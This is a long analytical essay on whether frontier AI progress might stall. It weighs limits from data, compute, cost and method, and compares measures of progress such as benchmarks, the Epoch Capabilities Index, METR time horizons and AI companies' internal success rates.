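Language models learn from human writing, and the supply of good writing is finite. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, some projections in Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, show developers exhausting that supply between 2026 and 2032. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel thinks developers are already running short of new, high-quality data.

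The numbers behind such dates are rough. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) estimates the stock of good public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's Claude wrote the article, so its figures need some caution. The most efficient way to train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would use about 20 trillion tokens.

A fivefold uncertainty about the stock of text has little effect on the date it runs out. A developer that follows the efficient recipe increases model size and text in step, so its need for text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, it needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. Going from 20 trillion tokens to 50 trillion then takes about 14 months, and a stock five times larger than expected delays exhaustion by only two years. The argument is strong as long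 as developers keep following the recipe.

If human-written text runs short, AI developers have alternatives, but the obvious ones are weaker than optimists suggest. One is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from, but it has still not replaced real data in pre-training, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Another is better training. News Anyway cites Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that outscored Falcon 180B, the leading open model of a year earlier, with about one twenty-second of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Meta saved compute by using more text, which doesn't help if text is what runs out.

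The best reply to the argument that a shortage of text will stall progress is that models can also improve through reinforcement learning. A model that attempts a mathematics problem a thousand times produces its own training material, so the developer needs problems and a reliable way to check answers instead of more human writing. Developers have already improved models this way without a matching increase in text. The method works much less well where nobody can build a reliable checker, so a shortage of text could still hold models back at tasks such as judging a novel or settling a family argument.

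A shortage of text will probably slow pre-training before 2030 and may be doing so already. But it is a poor reason to expect AI progress as a whole to stall, since gains from reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and better algorithms would continue.

### Chips and electricity

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, collects this and other estimates from Epoch AI. The number of chips per training cluster has grown about 1.7 times a year, the length of training runs 1.5 times and the speed of chips 1.4 times. (Together these make about 3.6, partly because they cover a longer period, so they don't explain the whole of the recent growth.)

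Longer training runs are the easiest of these to rule out as a lasting source of growth. At this rate, a run that takes four months in 2026 would take more than 13 months by 2029, and the developer would finish with a model designed around ideas over a year old. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute depends mostly on the size of the largest clusters. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5× a year, so compute growth seems likely to fall from 5× towards 2.5× a year before 2030, even without problems in chip supply.

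Electricity supply could slow growth further. The energy efficiency of those supercomputers improves by about 34% a year, too slowly to keep the power they draw from nearly doubling annually. At that rate, a developer that needed one gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need about 12 by 2030. Local opposition is also growing. According to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

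Some of the past growth also came from spare capacity that the industry could use only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that when ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Chipmakers could redesign those chips for AI and switch factories over to the new versions. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, but future growth can't come from switching the same factories again.

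AI developers use the same chips to serve customers and to train models. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens from AI models is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A developer that serves its customers first may have fewer chips left for training, even in a year when it buys many.

The strongest reply is that a shortage of chips or electricity slows growth in compute without ending it. On the figures in the table, doubling compute each year still gives about three-quarters of the recent pace. Developers can also train one model across several sites, or build in countries where data centres aren't put to a vote. A forecaster who expects a stall from chips and electricity alone has to explain why growth in compute would stop altogether and why better algorithms wouldn't make up for it.

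Chips and power stations are easier to forecast because people order them years ahead. If orders for 2028 are too small to support even a doubling, anyone can find that out in 2027.

### The cost of training

AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Heffernan. At that rate, increasing compute fivefold each year requires spending about 3.4 times as much as the year before.

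Second Thoughts describes the development of a leading model as a multi-billion-dollar undertaking, so $5 billion is a reasonable figure for illustration. If costs grow 3.4 times a year, a model that costs $5 billion in 2026 would be followed by models costing $17 billion in 2027, $56 billion in 2028 and $190 billion in 2029. By comparison, Világgazdaság counted more than $500 billion in AI-related borrowing across the whole industry in 2026, as of December. A developer can reuse its chips for the next model, but that doesn't save enough to sustain three more years of growth at this rate. Unless sales grow about as fast as costs, fivefold growth will probably end by 2029.

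This is the most precisely dated of the arguments, and AI100's panel makes a version of it. According to Constantin, the panel thinks compute for frontier models costs too much. Only a few companies can afford it even now. Second Thoughts counts five that have been able to spend that much, three of which are "not getting success for their money".

Even if spending stops growing, chips keep getting cheaper. A flat budget buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. Together with better algorithms, that adds about 9 ECI points a year on the central estimate. For progress to stall, spending would have to fall quickly. Whether that could happen depends on developers' sales and debts, which need a separate test.

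### An ability that more training can't supply

Marcus and LeCun argue that the method itself is limited. Before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun said of large language models (LLMs) that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two versions of this view. Some researchers think the structure of a language model prevents it from ever representing the world as people do. Others think the way the models are trained keeps them from learning as well as people.

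The complaint about training is the easier one to check. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours at the wheel to get a Florida driving licence, while language models need trillions of words to learn to write well. That difference is real, and more of the same training won't remove it. But it may not matter much for the next few years, because a developer can train one model at enormous expense and then run millions of copies.

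Neither version gives a date, and the limit might stop progress only at a level of ability far beyond any human's. Transformer's writer sees little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and calls the contrary view a hunch.

Examples of tasks that current models can't do are weaker evidence of a technical limit than they seem. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, treat a limitation measured on one model as evidence about that model on that date. A demonstrated ability lasts, since later models add to it. They read the record since 2019 as showing that later models have overcome such limitations within months. The rule is sound, but the record behind it can mislead, because people like to retell the failures that later models fixed and talk less about the ones that remain.

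A good test of whether AI lacks an ability names a task that requires that ability, before any system has done the task. Many people would have chosen original mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a large advance on a problem connected with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, says that certain points called zeros all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown this for about 42% of them, and Claude's proof raised the figure to more than 66%. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the employee who asked for the proof had no mathematical training and left every mathematical choice to the model. People then condensed the argument and closed gaps in it, a computer checked every step, and a separate proof later reached the same figure.

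This is strong evidence that language models can do new mathematics. Marcus could fairly reply that a language model didn't do it alone. Claude coordinated about sixty helper agents, and the proof-checking software follows explicit symbolic rules, much like the NetHack program he praised in 2022. He may well be right that language models need to be combined with such systems. But developers are already combining them, so that need doesn't give us reason to expect AI progress to stall.

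There is therefore no good current estimate of when AI would reach this limit, so it is a weak reason to expect a stall next year. If the limit held, progress would continue on every task that doesn't need the missing ability, and those may be most of the tasks that many businesses care about.

### The reports of November 2024

In late 2024, people inside the industry began to say that pre-training was yielding smaller gains. Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations. The Information reported similar trouble with the next flagship models at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped start the race for scale, said that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. News Anyway mistakenly refers to Sutskever as "she", but its summary of these reports is broadly right.

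The people quoted were good sources, because they had seen results that no outsider could see and some of them had reasons to say the opposite. Their claim also does well on the first question of the test, since it named a method, and on the evidence, since it described things that had already happened.

It also seems to have been true. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.49 units above the original GPT-4 after nearly two years, or about 0.25 units a year. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which could reason at length, ran at about 0.43 units a year. So without the reasoning models, progress might have continued at about 60% of its actual speed. This comparison is crude, because OpenAI would have put more effort into pre-training if it had nothing else to try. Still, it suggests that even in the situation the insiders described, AI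 progress would have slowed rather than stalled.

AI progress continued with reasoning models, although many readers had taken the reports to mean that it was ending altogether. OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length greatly improved its performance on mathematics and code, and it could increase that training a great deal before the cost became comparable to pre-training. Its o1 model scored 2.28 on the same scale and o3 scored 2.51, both well above GPT-4.5.

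This was foreseeable, since OpenAI had previewed o1 two months before the reports. Anyone who asked which ways around the limit developers knew would have found one in a product already on sale. Sutskever didn't claim that progress was over. He has since described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said that the field is back to "the age of research again, just with big computers".

### When to expect a new method

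A new method won't necessarily turn up every time an old one starts to yield less, and the claim that "someone will think of something" is as vague as the claim that "AI is hitting a wall".

A forecaster can reasonably count on a new method if it already works on a small scale, does not depend on the input that is running short, and has had little money spent on it. Reasoning models met all three conditions in November 2024. The projects that Transformer describes are at an earlier stage. Several researchers have left frontier companies to work on world models, which learn how an environment behaves, or on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Their projects have billions of dollars in funding, but a forecaster would be rash to rely on them for progress in 2027.

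If forecasters can't identify a likely next breakthrough, they have to estimate the chance of one from a base rate. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrived in 2017, large-scale pre-training took off around 2020, and reasoning models appeared in 2024. One such advance every three or four years suggests about a 25% chance of another in any given year, and about 75% over five years if the years are independent. This rate comes from three examples picked with hindsight, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

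Even so, the base rate is useful. Someone who forecasts a ten-year stall needs to explain why nobody will find a new method in that time. But hoping for an unknown method is a poor reply to someone who forecasts a stall within twelve months and gives good evidence that every current method is running out.

### The one-off boost

Some optimists accept a more careful argument for a slowdown. Developers have recently raised their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending on compute. That can't go on, because spending on reinforcement learning can't exceed the total.

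Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute, total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the developer increases reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold a year. Reinforcement learning would then use 10% of the total after one year and all of it after two. From then on, its compute could grow only as fast as the total, fivefold a year. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would fall by nearly 60%.

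*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's revised figures of January 2026, forecasts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. The essay still gives a median of three years until human-level AI. METR had measured the older pace as a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, so a return to it would be a clear slowdown but nowhere near a stall.

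The logic is good, and the argument deserves more attention than most stall forecasts get. Its weakness is that outsiders can't see what share of compute goes to reinforcement learning. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset size and training length for several of their largest systems. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the boost has already ended or has two years left. METR's figures for late 2026 still show fast growth, which counts against an early end to the boost, but it could still end in 2027.

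Another boost may also have begun before the current one ends. Tillman (*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, 2026) thinks the recent acceleration came largely from letting models spend more compute on each answer. At first, extra compute stopped helping once a model used more per task than it had in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, and Tillman expects developers to raise the limit further through better handling of long contexts and many agents working together.

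This route is also limited by budgets. Claude used about 31 million tokens on the Riemann problem. A month later OpenAI used about 130 billion, over 4,000 times as many, on a proof about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians are still checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for that run. The problems and the companies differ, but another 4,000-fold increase would cost more than ten billion dollars at those prices. If Sevilla is right about the coming shortage of capacity, developers may run out of room for further gains from this route quite soon.

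One-off boosts are a reason to expect uneven progress, with slower stretches whenever one runs out before the next is ready. A forecaster who cites them to predict a stall should say which boost is ending and why the next won't arrive in time.

### The AI100 panel and METR

In November 2026, two expert groups published assessments five days apart that seem to contradict each other. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, while the AI100 panel wrote that scaling is running into limits of data and compute.

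The panel's twelve members include Sara Hooker, whose essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" appeared earlier in the year, so its view of scaling is no surprise. The panel names the inputs, but its main takeaway, as Smith reproduces it, gives no date at which progress would suffer. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it was predicting a change of method rather than a stall. Its members also joked that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it".

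In the same year, Stanford's own AI Index described AI capability as "accelerating, not plateauing", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Both statements can be true, because the AI Index was describing how well models perform, while the panel was describing the supply of inputs that developers had used to build them.

METR's researchers looked for limits in algorithms, compute and data at Anthropic and saw nothing that would prevent further progress. Their finding covers only one company for one year, and they were not confident about it. Infobae reports that their understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the eleven-week investigation.

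Outsiders can't check the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the researchers could share their main conclusions freely, but that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. This reason is believable, but it still leaves readers with little evidence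 for judging the conclusion.

METR's tentative finding soon lost its hedges, becoming "there are no clear bottlenecks in the way" in thezvi's account. METR had claimed only that it had not seen a bottleneck, which is weaker than claiming to know that there isn't one.

The two assessments differ most on compute. The panel thinks compute has become too expensive, while METR saw no sign that it would hold Anthropic back within a year. Their different time spans explain much of the disagreement, since Anthropic can pay for another year of larger training runs even if nobody can pay for five. Világgazdaság also reports that Anthropic has decided to postpone training its next models by at least six weeks, to January. That would not contradict METR's finding, because METR was looking for technical obstacles and this delay is deliberate.

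A forecaster should still adjust somewhat for METR's finding. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance to a serious technical bottleneck at Anthropic within twelve months, and METR's researchers would have missed half of all real bottlenecks but never reported a false one. The chance then falls to about 11%. The change should be smaller for the industry as a whole, since other developers may face different problems, and close to zero for a forecast about 2031.

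## Choosing measurements that could show a stall

Arguments about limits can make a stall seem more or less likely, but only a measurement can show that one has begun. People mostly use six kinds: single benchmarks, the ECI, time horizons, success on real work inside AI companies, economic use, and users' impressions. A good measure must have room left to rise and must track the same thing from year to year. The measures that best meet these two requirements are mostly the furthest from real work.

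### Single benchmarks

To benchmark a model, a developer or an outside tester runs it on a fixed set of tasks and reports the share it gets right. In a stall, one frontier model after another would get about the same score, but this also happens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are already near the highest possible.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, was for years the standard test of language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its history. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately reach is about 93.5%.

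| Model | Year | Score | Gain in points | Points below 93.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | – | 49.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 42.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 1.5 | 3.3 |

MMLU gains shrank after 2023 as models neared the test's ceiling, which could be mistaken for a collapse in AI progress. GPT-4o closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4's score and the ceiling, and GPT-4.1 closed about a third of what remained. If the next two models each closed a third of the remaining gap, they would gain 1.0 and 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Meanwhile, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to around three hours for GPT-5. Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

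The simplest check for saturation is to look at a harder test of the same kind, because a real stall would flatten scores on both tests. Humanity's Last Exam covers a similar range of subjects, and its best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

A single benchmark can also hide a stall. Developers can train for a popular test, so its score may climb for a while after general ability has stopped improving. A forecast about one benchmark is worth making only when the best score is well away from both ends of the scale, and even then the result is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

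### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D by fitting the ECI's formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), to the models' benchmark scores.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope α of 1. One model scores 73% on the easy benchmark. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, or 2. Another model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 3. The second model is one unit more capable, although the two never took the same test.

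On the ECI, a stall means that new models stop beating the best existing score. The index avoids saturation only as long as it includes tests that the best models still fail. On the easy benchmark above, a score of 95% implies a capability of 3.9 and a score of 97% implies 4.5. Those two percentage points correspond to about a year of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, and a few faulty questions could create or conceal them. New, harder benchmarks solve this problem, but hardly any model does well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones as a result.

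The ECI could also keep rising while progress stalled in some areas. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

A deeper objection to every measure in this section comes from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. One extra point may be a trivial improvement at one place on the scale and a huge one at another. This is right, but it weakens claims of a slowdown more than claims of a stall. Saying that progress has halved requires assuming that a point in 2027 is worth as much as a point in 2025, while saying that it has stopped requires knowing only that the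 new models are no better than the old ones.

OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, so the gap isn't good evidence of acceleration, but neither looks like a stall.

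### Time horizons

METR runs a model six times on each task in its suite and has people review suspicious runs for cheating before it fits the curve that gives the time horizon.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. In log-odds, where zero means 50% success, these rates are +1.39 and −1.39. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so the fitted line crosses zero after two doublings. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

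This works well when the suite has plenty of tasks that the model fails. But suppose a stronger model completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has only ten 16-hour tasks and none longer. If the model completes five of the ten, its time horizon is 16 hours. Six would make it 25 hours, seven 49 hours, and eight nearly 190 hours. Each extra success moves the estimate further than the last, because the crossing point lies beyond the longest task and METR has to extrapolate to it.

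Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR later added a notice to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. When a time-horizon suite saturates, its estimates get noisier rather than leveling off as benchmark scores do. That noise could easily hide a stall, since two equally good models might come out at 8 and 20 hours.

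Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 and require someone suitable to spare a month. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that many of the human times for long tasks are already guesses. If those guesses are double the true times, the part of the time horizon based on them will also be double what it should be.

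METR doesn't test every model either, so a flat stretch on the chart may only mean that METR hasn't measured the best model yet. When it last updated the chart, in May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

### Success on real work

OpenAI measures how often AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) succeed at the research its staff give them, which is closer to what most people want to know. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

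The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports these figures and OpenAI's main caveat, that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

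A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring went from 20% of the tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But a changing mix is unlikely to explain everything, because at those rates even a March list made up entirely of serving code would have had a 25% success rate, slightly above the 23% that OpenAI reported.

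The mix of tasks could also get harder, because people tend to hand over harder work as their tools improve. Success could then stay at 46% for years while the agents got steadily better, which would look just like a stall. OpenAI could tell the two apart by having each new model attempt a fixed sample of old tasks.

OpenAI's definition of success also matters. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as tasks completed without human intervention. Anyone comparing the two sets of figures should check that OpenAI defined success the same way in both.

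### Economic use and users' impressions

If AI stopped improving, customers might stop increasing their spending on it, but they showed no sign of this at the start of 2026. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents was worth about $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, so the figure measures how much researchers use the agents, not what they would pay for them.

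Spending on AI is a poor sign of whether progress has stalled because it depends on too many other things. Firms take years to adopt a technology, so their spending on AI could keep growing long after the models had stopped improving. A recession or a price war could keep spending flat during a year of rapid progress.

Users' impressions are the fastest and least reliable measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on benchmarks when OpenAI released it in November 2026, but thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that most of the feedback was negative. Users mainly complained that it solved extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what they wanted. A disappointed user could easily mistake that weakness for a stall in AI progress.

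Impressions can be too favourable as well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Timing people at work would be better, but METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that this has become harder because many developers now run several agents at once.

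Even a well-run survey may use a comparison that can't reveal a stall. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is good evidence of progress since 2024, but it can't show whether progress stopped last summer. The same researchers should compare the two latest models, without knowing which is which, to test that.

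### Naam's case against METR's chart

Naam thinks forecasters have relied far too heavily on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario AI 2027, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam compared such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The time horizon at 80% success implied by a model's ECI score was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

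His ratios can be converted back into times. A similar conversion gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours, or about three working days, for the best model of September 2026. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

METR could reply that it never claimed otherwise. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone familiar with the project. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a 33-fold gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude. This reply defends METR, but not the people who treat its chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, whom Naam is mainly criticising.

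Naam lists three objections that others have raised: the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The conversion is a weak point, because the figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well into the range where METR's suite at the time was unreliable.

Impossible tasks may matter even more. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in someone else's system, or to get a result from data that don't contain it. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% time horizon becomes very short, however good the agent is. METR's suite should contain few impossible tasks, so part of Naam's gap may come from comparing that suite with a set of tasks that includes more of them.

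OpenAI's two published pairs of success rates also allow a rough check of Naam's claim that real-work time horizons grew slowly from June to October, although they cover a slightly longer period. We can treat the two groups of tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and draw the kind of line METR uses through the two points for each month.

| Time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
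| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figure for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and its doubling time of about 19 months is as slow as he says. But at 50% success, the same data give a doubling time of about five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so by this measure progress on real work isn't much slower.

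The 80% row is also fragile, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 24 minutes and would have grown 1.9-fold, while the 50% row would barely change. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much better answer than any fitted line.

Naam therefore argues convincingly that agents are much less dependable on real research than METR's chart suggests to a casual reader. His claim about growth may also be right at 80% success, but these data don't establish it.

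### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Two weeks before Naam's essay came out, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times the old rate). The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

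A multiple like this depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. A company that now gains 20 points a year has doubled its pace if it used to gain 10, but has sped up only 1.4-fold if it used to gain 14. METR itself notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says the index covers easily verified tasks and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

Wording also matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 correctly, but they give readers quite different impressions.

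Outsiders can't settle these questions because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised a report with the company's analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement is some evidence for them, since he has seen the data, but he isn't independent of the company.

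The redactions matter much more for a forecast of runaway progress than for one of a stall. Someone who predicts that AI will soon improve itself without human help needs to know whether the true multiple is 1.3 or 3, and why. But even 1.1, the lowest figure METR obtained, means improvement is faster than before, so someone who thinks that progress at Anthropic has already stalled would have to argue that the benchmark scores are wrong or irrelevant.

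### Models the public hasn't seen

METR's estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times the old rate, and adding the newer models raised it to 1.9. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

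So the public frontier can lag behind the best models developers have built. If every leading developer held its best model back for four months, the public ECI would fall about 5 points behind at the recent pace, and a chart of public models could go flat for those months while the technology kept improving.

The lag can also hide a stall from public measures for a time. A developer whose research stopped producing gains in July could keep releasing finished models until the autumn, and outsiders would see normal progress throughout. Someone who needs to know about the research sooner, such as a regulator, should ask for scores arranged by the date each model finished training, as METR did.

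### METR's update of 20 November

METR's new capability update, by Kinniment and colleagues, partly addresses the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. They added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend in task length continued, reaching about a working week according to Faisal.

Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that he wasn't surprised and that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

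One set of results can't show a trend, so it can't show that models' judgment has stalled. Even a second zero next year would be hard to interpret, because models could go from hopeless to nearly useful without scoring a point. MMLU has the same defect at the top of its scale, where models score too high for further improvement to show. It would be better for METR's staff to grade the proposed evaluations from 0 to 10, which would capture partial improvement.

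### Low levels, slow growth and stalls

Much of the November 2026 disagreement comes from treating three findings as one. AI may be less capable than a forecaster expected, it may be improving more slowly than expected, or it may have stopped improving. For example, a forecaster might put the time horizon at 8 hours today and expect it to double every four months.

| What turns out to be true | Time horizon today | A year later |
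| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast is right | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| The level is lower than forecast | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Growth is slower than forecast (doubling every eight months) | 8 hours | 23 hours |
| AI progress has stalled | 8 hours | 8 hours |

A lower level with the same growth rate delays all later progress by a fixed period, here eight months. Slower growth is more serious in the long run because the shortfall widens every year.

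GPT-5 was a mild disappointment. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that AI might reach a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over 2 hours on METR's original task suite and around 3 hours on its larger 2026 suite. But time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically, so progress sped up in a year when many commentators thought it was flattening.

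Forecasters also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March, she considered the forecast much too conservative. By November, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which was near the top of her range, though this was measured on a revised set of tasks.

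Naam's evidence is mostly about the current level of AI performance on real work, not how fast it improves. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on both real work and benchmarks doubles every four months, real work lags benchmarks by about 20 months. If he is also right about growth, the delay is much longer. Going from 12 minutes to a full working day at 80% success takes just over five doublings, which is less than two years at four months each but more than eight years at 19 months each.

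A firm deciding whether to replace its junior researchers should care a lot about which of these is right. But neither is a stall, and the OpenAI success rates that Naam relies on roughly doubled in seven months.

### Which measures could settle a claim

The ranking below applies to claims that frontier AI progress in general has stalled. The ECI comes first because it combines many tests and can add new ones as old ones saturate. Success on real work would rank first if a company published results on a fixed set of tasks. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether a small change in any of these numbers is more than noise.

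| Rank | Measure | A stall would look like | What could imitate or hide one | Latest reading | What it could settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ECI | New models stop beating the best score | Held-back models; too few hard tests; gains only in code and mathematics | 14 points a year; 16.4 on OpenAI's version | Most claims about public frontier models |
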